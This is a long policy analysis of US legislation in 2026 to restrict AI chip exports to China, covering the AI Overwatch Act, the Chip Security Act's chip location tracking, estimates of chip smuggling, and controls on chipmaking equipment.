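Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes it as a response to the H200 decision. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with two more senators from each party.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data-centre chips into two classes. Commerce could license a "covered" chip for China only after notifying Congress, and it would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip.

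The bill covers any chip that reaches any of the October 2023 thresholds for computing power and density. It also covers any chip that reads its memory at 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, regardless of computing power, a test the 2023 rule lacked. Khawam wasn't certain that the House version would cover Nvidia's H20. The Senate version clearly does, because the H20 reads memory at nearly three times that rate.

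A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its performance density is at least 21 and its TPP is at least 1,600. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19, is below both the 21,000 TPP limit and the density limit. Chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 are restricted if they reach the lower October 2023 thresholds.

| Chip | TPP | Sales to China under the Senate bill |
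|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia's main Blackwell chips | over 31,000 | Refused |
| A new chip as fast as the H200 | 15,832 | Refused |
| A new chip as fast and as dense as the H20 | 2,368 | Possible, after notice to Congress |

The stricter test is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip for the Chinese market, such as the weakened Blackwell that Trump had once said he might allow. It makes designing around the rules nearly impossible, though Khawam thinks it makes it entirely so. The memory test applies only to covered chips, so Nvidia could build a new chip with arithmetic as slow as the H20's and much faster memory, and Commerce would still be free to license it.

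### What officials would have to certify

Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the application, with the number of chips, the buyer and the licence conditions, at least 30 days before approving a covered chip sale. The period would be 60 days for applications sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is mostly away.

Commerce would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It would have to certify too that the sale won't leave Americans short of chips or of the high-bandwidth memory inside them, and that it won't reduce the US lead in total installed computing power.

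An honest official would struggle to sign such a certificate for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so the certificates might stop more sales than Congress would. But the bill sets no penalty for officials who sign anyway. The certificates would be easier to sign under the version that went into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, for which Banks's office listed a narrower set of promises covering American supply, foundry capacity, existing rules on buyers, and remote access.

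As introduced, the Senate bill would also cancel every existing licence for covered chips going to China. Commerce would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after it gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell chips could shorten the freeze by submitting it quickly. But the strategy must include a judgment on whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, so officials who rely on the market-access argument would have to defend it in writing, with the intelligence agencies involved.

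### Easier exports to friendly countries

FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) says the bill would speed up exports to allies and partners, though the bill gives trusted status to American companies, not to countries. A company that Commerce designated a "trusted United States person" could install chips without a licence anywhere outside Hong Kong, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, provided it kept ownership and control of the chips.

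To qualify for the exemption, a company would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, meet security standards, check its customers and pass yearly audits. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The AI diffusion rule had offered American cloud companies a similar arrangement but limited how much computing power they could put in any one middle-tier country. The bill has no such limit, so Amazon or Microsoft could build more freely in Poland or India, but a Polish or Indian company wanting its own chips would gain nothing directly. The bill requires Commerce only to "consider options" for extending the exemption to allied countries.

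### The president's veto

Under the House version, Congress could block a licence during the 30 days by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. Mast took this from the procedure that has applied to major arms sales since 1976. A joint resolution needs a majority in each chamber, and the president can veto it. He probably would, because his own Commerce Department had proposed the sale. Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the 1976 procedure, and none has stopped a sale.

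The ban on restricted chips would instead require officials to refuse the licence, and a president who wanted to sell Blackwells would have to persuade Congress to pass another law. Opponents could block that law by defeating it in either chamber. The ban gives him no waiver, even in an emergency. He could veto it only when it first reached his desk, and its supporters made a veto politically harder by putting the ban in the defence bill.

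The Senate version, as introduced, keeps the notice but leaves out the joint resolution, which is a small loss given the record on arms sales. The notice would still have some value, because journalists and members of Congress would learn who was buying the chips before they shipped. For arms sales, the most useful oversight happens weeks before the formal notice, when the State Department shows the committees a planned sale. It usually waits if a senior member objects. This custom depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored an objection and went ahead with $8 billion of arms for Israel. No similar custom exists for chips, and Congress would have to start one with an administration whose policy the bill was meant to restrain.

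Khawam would still prefer notice and review even for the strongest chips, because a ban can remain law long after the reasons for it have gone. This more flexible procedure would also let officials quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked. That is a fair point about technology law in general, but a hawk who thinks Blackwell chips in China would be dangerous has little reason to rely on a procedure that has never blocked a sale. Khawam also concedes that the procedure works only if the executive accepts oversight as legitimate.

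Some opponents argued that the bill intruded on the president's authority over foreign affairs. That objection is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has also overruled a president on technology exports to China before, when it used the defence bill for 1999 to move commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export controls to the State Department's stricter ones.

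### Forty-two votes to two

Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. The two Republicans who voted no, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, didn't speak at the meeting. A third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* quotes him warning that "Congress is not a good regulator". He feared that a review at the end of the licensing process would hold up production, and suggested moving it to the beginning. Mast answered the free-market objection by saying that if the chips were only for playing Xbox games, Huang could sell as many as he liked to anyone, and Congress would have no business interfering.

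Democrats wanted a stricter bill. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, had proposed banning H200 sales outright, and said he wished this bill did so. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island offered an amendment declaring that selling H200s to China endangered national security, and Republicans voted it down. The result was lopsided partly because the bill let Republicans restrict future sales without saying that Trump had been wrong about the H200.

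The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* names three supporting organisations, FDD Action, American Compass and ARI. FDD Action (2026) endorsed the House bill because it would treat chips like weapons, and repeated the GAIN AI argument that American firms shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese ones for chips. When it later endorsed the Senate bill, it cited Chris McGuire's calculation that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The January rule allowed fewer than a third of that number of chips.

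Before the vote, ARI gave Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the arguments against the bill, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. The fact sheet said China had admitted that it couldn't beat the United States in AI without better chips, and that the bill would support Trump's AI action plan by speeding up exports to allies. The margin was 40 votes, so the fact sheet is very unlikely to have decided the outcome. But it shows a safety-oriented group helping Republicans defend the bill as Trump's own policy while the White House's AI adviser was calling it an attack on the president.

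### Sacks and the influencers

The week before the vote, that adviser, David Sacks, shared a post on X with the comment "Correct." According to the post, the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China, and "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise selling H200s to China, but that he himself advised against it.

Around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, shortly before the committee met. They included Laura Loomer, Ryan Fournier and Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. Their posts shared phrases and arguments, and two contained the same typo, a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several called the bill a Democratic effort that would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, approve chip sales to China. The bill gave nobody in Congress the power to approve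 a sale.

The shared wording is good evidence that the posts had a common source, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for them. Model Republic, the publication that documented the pattern, found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously coordinated paid political campaigns without disclosing them. The publication didn't identify a funder.

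Members of the committee were less cautious. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions, and Warren Davidson of Ohio blamed foreign governments and corporate lobbyists. Mast wrote to Huang on X about "you and your paid minions". Nvidia had a motive, since Huang publicly opposed the bill and the company stood to lose billions. But when Khawam reviewed the episode in March, Nvidia had confirmed no connection, and nobody had established whether anyone had paid for the posts.

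Like the "doomer" campaign of the previous autumn, this one attacked the people who had supposedly written the bill more than the bill's contents. It failed to stop the bill in committee, but it may have had more effect on Republican leaders, who had to decide whether the whole House would vote. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, had taken no position by the time the committee finished.

### How long would the Blackwell ban last?

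Accounts of the bill give very different answers.

| Version | Stated length of the ban |
|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | Two years (Axios); at least two years (Meeks, in Roll Call) |
| Senate bill as introduced, April 2026 | No end date (U.S. Senate) |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | 18 months (Office of Senator Jim Banks) |
| Revised draft, November 2026 | Permanent (Lau and colleagues) |
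| Version that leaders approved, December 2026 | At least 18 months (Eastland) |

The text introduced in April explains most of the disagreement. It orders Commerce to deny all licences for restricted chips and sets no end date, so the ban continues indefinitely if officials do nothing. The 24 months in the bill apply to the thresholds that define a restricted chip, which can't be changed until two years after Commerce submits its AI strategy. After that, officials may raise the thresholds, but only if a committee of the departments that review export licences approves by majority vote and the change doesn't harm national security. They must also consult Congress and update the strategy at least 30 days beforehand.

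The bill as introduced was therefore a permanent ban that an administration could begin to relax after two years. In July the senators shortened the two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). They probably shortened the period in which the thresholds are fixed, in which case "permanent" and "at least 18 months" both describe the same provision. But according to Banks's own release, the bill extends Trump's ban "for 18 months", which suggests that the ban would expire. Congressional leaders had not published the final wording by 4 December 2026, so it was still unclear whether the ban would expire under the version likely to become law.

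The six-month difference could affect how much time Trump's officials have to loosen the ban. If the period began at the end of 2026, two years would end about three weeks before he leaves office in January 2029. Eighteen months would end in mid-2028, leaving them more than half a year.

### The defence bill from June to October 2026

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 NDAA on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Later that month, Mast filed the text of his bill with the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides which amendments the House can debate.

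The bigger step came in the Senate on 14 July, when the sponsors got the AI Overwatch Act into the manager's amendment to the defence bill, a package of changes that senior senators have already agreed on. The amendment also included the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, ARI welcomed all three bills. On the same day, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips. They opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

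By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The administration hadn't said publicly whether it supported the chip measures. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued that they could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy.

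### Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, was under investigation over chip smuggling.

The next day, Banks and Warren called in a joint statement for their bill to go into the NDAA. Jeffries, who expected to become speaker in January because his party had just won the House, said he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final text. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, also supported adding chip restrictions. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board said it didn't intend to bring him back, but reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance offered to have officials reassure the directors.

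Support for the bills predated the scandal. The House committee had voted for Overwatch ten months earlier, and senators had put it in their defence package in July. After the scandal, congressional leaders treated the legislation as more urgent, and siding with Nvidia became politically riskier. Chris MacKenzie of ARI said in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* that the remaining hurdle was the White House, and that it would now be "costly" for Trump's team to back Nvidia against Congress.

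The White House may already have been moving toward tighter controls before Huang's admission on 8 November. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, Mast disclosed the next day that the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese access to American chips through data centres abroad. Officials must have been working on those before Huang spoke. The White House still had not endorsed the bill, but a year earlier it had helped Nvidia defeat GAIN AI, so even this much cooperation was a considerable change.

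Huang's return kept the story in the news and drew in the administration. On 1 December he answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Mast afterwards accused him of "willful blindness" on national security. John Moolenaar said the testimony had badly damaged the company's credibility. Nvidia had long told Congress that strict conditions and careful compliance made new laws unnecessary, and members were now less inclined to believe this.

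Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee and admitted that until recently he hadn't clearly seen "Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Warren went beyond Huang's conduct and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

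### The position on 4 December 2026

Shortly before that hearing began, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the three chip bills in the final defence package. Eastland's anonymous sources said Scott was the last congressional leader whose approval the bills needed, and that the bills had changed little. The negotiators expected to release the package within days. As of 4 December, they had not published it and neither chamber had voted on it.

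GAIN AI had failed a year earlier at this stage, which is when the White House usually asks for its final changes. The AI Overwatch Act was in a stronger position, since House leaders of both parties supported chip restrictions and Trump had said repeatedly that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips. If he objected, he would have to veto the whole defence bill. He had done that once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

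Delay wouldn't have helped Nvidia much either. If the defence bill failed in December, the sponsors would have to start again in January, but with Jeffries as speaker and Democratic majorities in both chambers. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had already promised to investigate Nvidia's management and the administration.

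## Would tracking chips stop smuggling, and who supports it?

Export limits do little if buyers can get the chips anyway, and by 2026 there was a lot of evidence that they could. The Chip Security Act, another of the three chip bills headed for the defence package, would require exporters to track their chips' locations. Members of Congress could support it without agreeing on which chips China should be allowed to buy.

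### How the chips reach China

Most smugglers buy chips legally in a country where Nvidia can sell freely, then move them. Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress described two main routes in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In one, a shell company buys fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in a third country and re-exports them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers or Nvidia itself, and send some of the chips on to China. Smugglers may disguise a shipment simply by labelling it as tea or toys.

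Some front companies are in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that two men created a fake property company in Tampa to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips once they arrive, so dealers advertise them openly. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses trade and corporate records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most were for institutions with government and defence ties. The chips were worth only $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts.

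BIS has little money to stop smuggling. It had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases alone.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. One was a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, and that brokers sent most of them on to China.

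In the indictment, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but they give no specific figure for arrivals in other periods, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). For the rest, they point out that the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges. Nvidia said it had known nothing of the scheme and didn't service diverted machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

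The public case against Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is weaker and rests mainly on a gap between two counts. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit.

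According to press reports collected in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials, and is now criminal. Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it complies with export control laws and will cooperate with US authorities.

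### How many chips?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They assigned plausible ranges to unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from those ranges and adds up the results. At their middle estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

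Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026, covering smuggling through the end of 2025. One method started from alleged cases of diversion, which added up to computing power equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its middle estimate was 530,000 H100s. The other method multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each probably sold, and its middle estimate was 700,000. Combining the two gave a middle estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The combined middle estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power.

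Much of that range comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI thought investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of it. At 10%, the true total would be ten times what they had found, and at 80% it would be a quarter larger. The alleged total is also uncertain, because the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about 252,000 of the 282,000. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out not to have been smuggled, the total would fall by two-fifths.

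ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not fully independent. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers who lied to Malaysian customs would create such a gap, but so could differences in how countries classify goods.

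Some larger estimates of smuggling are doubtful. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who say more than a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. Nvidia legally sold China about that many weakened chips in 2024 alone, so the figure may include legal sales.

Huang used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons would be easy to track. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him. In October 2026 Nvidia still called the diversion insignificant next to the capacity China already had. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. By December Huang had stopped calling smuggling "fake news", according to John Moolenaar's account of his testimony in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia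 made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

### Timing a reply

Location verification means checking by technical means that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS works poorly for this because satellite signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. The leading proposal is instead to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

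A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, and the message has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km a second × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a correct reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip isn't in China.

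A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because the message may have taken a roundabout route or met congestion, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Malaysia on a bad connection. If there is no reply, the owner may have smuggled the chip, switched it off or never connected it to the internet. The method can therefore show that an honest owner has complied but can't prove smuggling, so BIS would have to investigate the chips that don't pass.

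Smugglers would find it hard to fake a faster reply. They could put a computer near the landmark to answer for the chip, but without the chip's key, that computer would have to forward the message to the real chip in China, and the reply would arrive too late. So the method depends on smugglers being unable to copy the key or alter the software that handles it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have some protection against reloading old software with known flaws, but probably isn't secure enough. The paper estimates that a ping-based system would be feasible in two to four years and would locate chips only roughly. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

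Officials also need a registry that matches each chip's key to its buyer, and landmarks close to the data centres. The closer a chip is to China, the faster it must reply. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply, to prove it was still in Vietnam. Malaysia is farther from China, so checks there can allow much more time.

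IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that this sum would pay for several dozen landmarks. Even at that price, BIS would still need investigators in Malaysia and elsewhere to visit buyers whose chips had stopped responding.

Such checks would probably work best against large fraud. A front company with 50,000 missing chips would have to explain why they weren't responding, and would have trouble getting more until it did. A dealer who buys 20 chips through a shell company and then closes it has less to lose. Catching only the large operators could still make a big difference, since two big cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion. But investigators may find large schemes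 easier to notice. If so, small schemes make up a larger share of actual diversion than of the list.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. The original House text covered the chips and computers already on the BIS control list for AI. It gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on each one before export.

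Within the same 180 days, Commerce would have had to make licence holders report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also have had a year to study further measures, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how illegally acquired chips worked. It would then have had two years to require any of those measures it thought appropriate.

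The sponsors soon loosened the main duty. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce one year instead of 180 days. It also required chips to be "secured by" a security mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, which leaves more room for checks that don't depend on a feature in the chip. The version Huizenga offered for the previous defence bill in August kept the one-year deadline.

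By November 2026 an exporter could comply through data centre inspections, sworn company statements or electronic pings, according to Infobae. Pings are the hardest of these to evade, and sworn statements are the easiest because a front company willing to smuggle chips is presumably also willing to lie about them.

The sponsors also gave up on disabling smuggled chips. A later version of the bill says it does not require any mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or "geofencing", which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. If BIS learned that a chip was in China, it could pursue whoever sent it there, but the chip would keep working.

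A House amendment dated 28 June 2026 puts more emphasis on study. It would require Commerce and other departments to assess which mechanisms could reliably show that a chip had been diverted, and what they would cost. Officials would also develop incentives for the industry to adopt such mechanisms and recommend a set that was feasible, cost-effective and good for American technological leadership (House Rules Committee, 2026). The version headed for the final defence package seems firmer. Eastland reports that it would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress hadn't published that version's wording or deadlines by 4 December.

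The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges. That count appears in the legislative record, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, and Huizenga's office gives the same figure. Bloomberg Government reported an uncounted voice vote, but the legislative record is the better source. By contrast, two Republicans on the committee had voted against the AI Overwatch Act in January.

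### Why hawks, safety groups and free marketeers like it

Hawks see the bill as a way to make existing controls work better. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said the United States needed confidence that any advanced chips it exported wouldn't end up with the Chinese military (Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill the day before the vote for much the same reason. Republicans could also support it without opposing Donald Trump, because his AI action plan had told officials to explore location verification.

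Safety-oriented groups want to stop smuggling too, but they also hope chip tracking could one day help verify an international agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists location tracking as one tool for this, alongside more ambitious secure processors that could enforce rules on the chip itself.

The Chip Security Act would provide only a small part of such a system. It covers exported American chips, not those in American data centres or those Huawei makes. Officials would also learn where a chip is but not what it is being used for, though the 2025 text had included a Commerce study of ways to check a chip's workload. The Act is still useful to safety groups as a first step, because the industry would gain experience with secure keys, landmarks and registries.

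Market-oriented supporters can see tracking as a substitute for blunter controls. According to the 2025 text, security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more countries. The text also called for Commerce to recommend such relaxations in its annual reports. To someone who disliked the AI diffusion rule's country limits, checking whether a Polish company still has its chips makes more sense than limiting how many Poland can buy.

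The Foundation for American Innovation supports the Chip Security Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate measure against smuggling. Dorsey (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, called the Chip Security Act a practical solution. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the act in June 2026. These companies could expect to gain business from it.

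The agreement on tracking may not extend to the stricter bill Foster plans to introduce in 2027. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. Many safety advocates would like this because it would give a government some control over how people use chips after export. People who supported tracking because it left legitimate buyers alone would be much harder to persuade.

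### Cost, security and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm his account.

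Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, saying its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Other critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for a backdoor in encrypted devices. The comparison isn't very close, because Clipper would have let officials read people's messages, while location verification gives a landmark server only a chip's identity and response time. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's supporters don't want backdoors either, and cites the clause on kill switches.

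That clause doesn't rule out accidental weaknesses. Any new software that answers messages from outside gives hackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect many data centres at once. The sponsors recognised this risk in 2025, when they told Commerce to consider whether further security measures would introduce new vulnerabilities. The risk is a good reason to test the software publicly and keep it simple.

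The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that software checks would still deter smuggling, because anyone diverting a large data centre's chips would have to fake the locations of thousands of them.

Privacy is a bigger concern for foreign customers than for Nvidia. The 2025 text would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user. A cloud company in Dubai or São Paulo might not want Washington to know where its equipment is, and its government might object even more. These buyers could turn to Huawei once it has enough chips to export. But buyers in many countries already have to deal with American licences, and some would probably accept tracking in return for easier access.

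CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends tighter controls on distribution and shipping instead. Commerce would certify distributors, and exporters would have to use approved shipping firms and digital documents that are harder to forge. These measures would help against chip shipments labelled as tea. They would do less to stop cloud companies that receive chips properly and later send them to China, and those companies handle the largest orders.

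Some of this may be possible without Congress. Grunewald and Fist argued in 2025 that BIS could use its existing licensing power to make foreign owners prove periodically that their chips weren't in China. The bill would not leave that decision to BIS.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed that the tool could identify which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could help against smuggling.

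On 30 November 2026, the day before House members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use tracking software. The software would verify which chips they had and where, so that the Commerce Department could audit them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

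This makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible. But at the time of Nvidia's announcement, the tool covered only a little over 100,000 of the millions of GPUs the company has sold. Nvidia also chooses which customers must use it, and it wants to keep those customers' orders. Moolenaar said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, knew of no checks on H200s after they reached China, even though the company had received internal reports of possible diversion.

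A law would apply to AMD and other chipmakers as well as Nvidia, and Nvidia couldn't drop the checks when Congress lost interest. It would also add compliance costs for Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, though probably smaller ones now that Nvidia is building much of the system.

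## What did the camps want done about chipmaking tools and rented computing?

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced American AI chip can still use chips that Chinese factories make with foreign machines, or rent American chips in a data centre abroad. By December 2026 Washington was moving to restrict both. The MATCH Act, the third chip bill headed for the defence package, covers the machines. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 covers renting, and the AI Overwatch Act would add to it.

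Someone who wants to sell China US chips to keep it dependent on them has good reason to deny it chipmaking tools, but much less reason to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power.

### Printing chips with older machines

Chip factories lay thin films on a silicon wafer, print patterns on them with light, etch away what they don't need, and repeat this many times. The printing step, lithography, is the one for which China most lacks machines of its own. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

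line width ≈ 0.3 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture of the lens

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, which lets them print lines about 12 nanometres wide in one exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, which limits them to lines about 43 nanometres wide. The finest lines in a "7-nanometre" chip are about 20 nanometres wide. A factory with only DUV machines therefore has to split the layers with these lines into several patterns and print them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time and can misalign the patterns, so fewer of the chips work.

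ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. In 2018, the first Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands to keep them out of China, according to CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), and ASML has never shipped one there. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. Testifying for the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee that China depended on ASML's immersion DUV machines for all its advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch government restricts exports of many of these machines but lets some Chinese firms buy certain models for making older kinds of chips. Ball said these firms then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines.

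The other big suppliers are Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American companies, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Together with ASML they sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, or 39% of their revenue, according to a House committee report covered in AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

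CNAS argues that chipmaking machines matter more than chips, because a smuggled chip needs replacing after a few years, while a lithography machine can keep making new chips.

### Why servicing matters

China already has more than 300 ASML machines. Its two main memory makers have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology site IO+. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to limit these companies, but a ban on servicing might work sooner.

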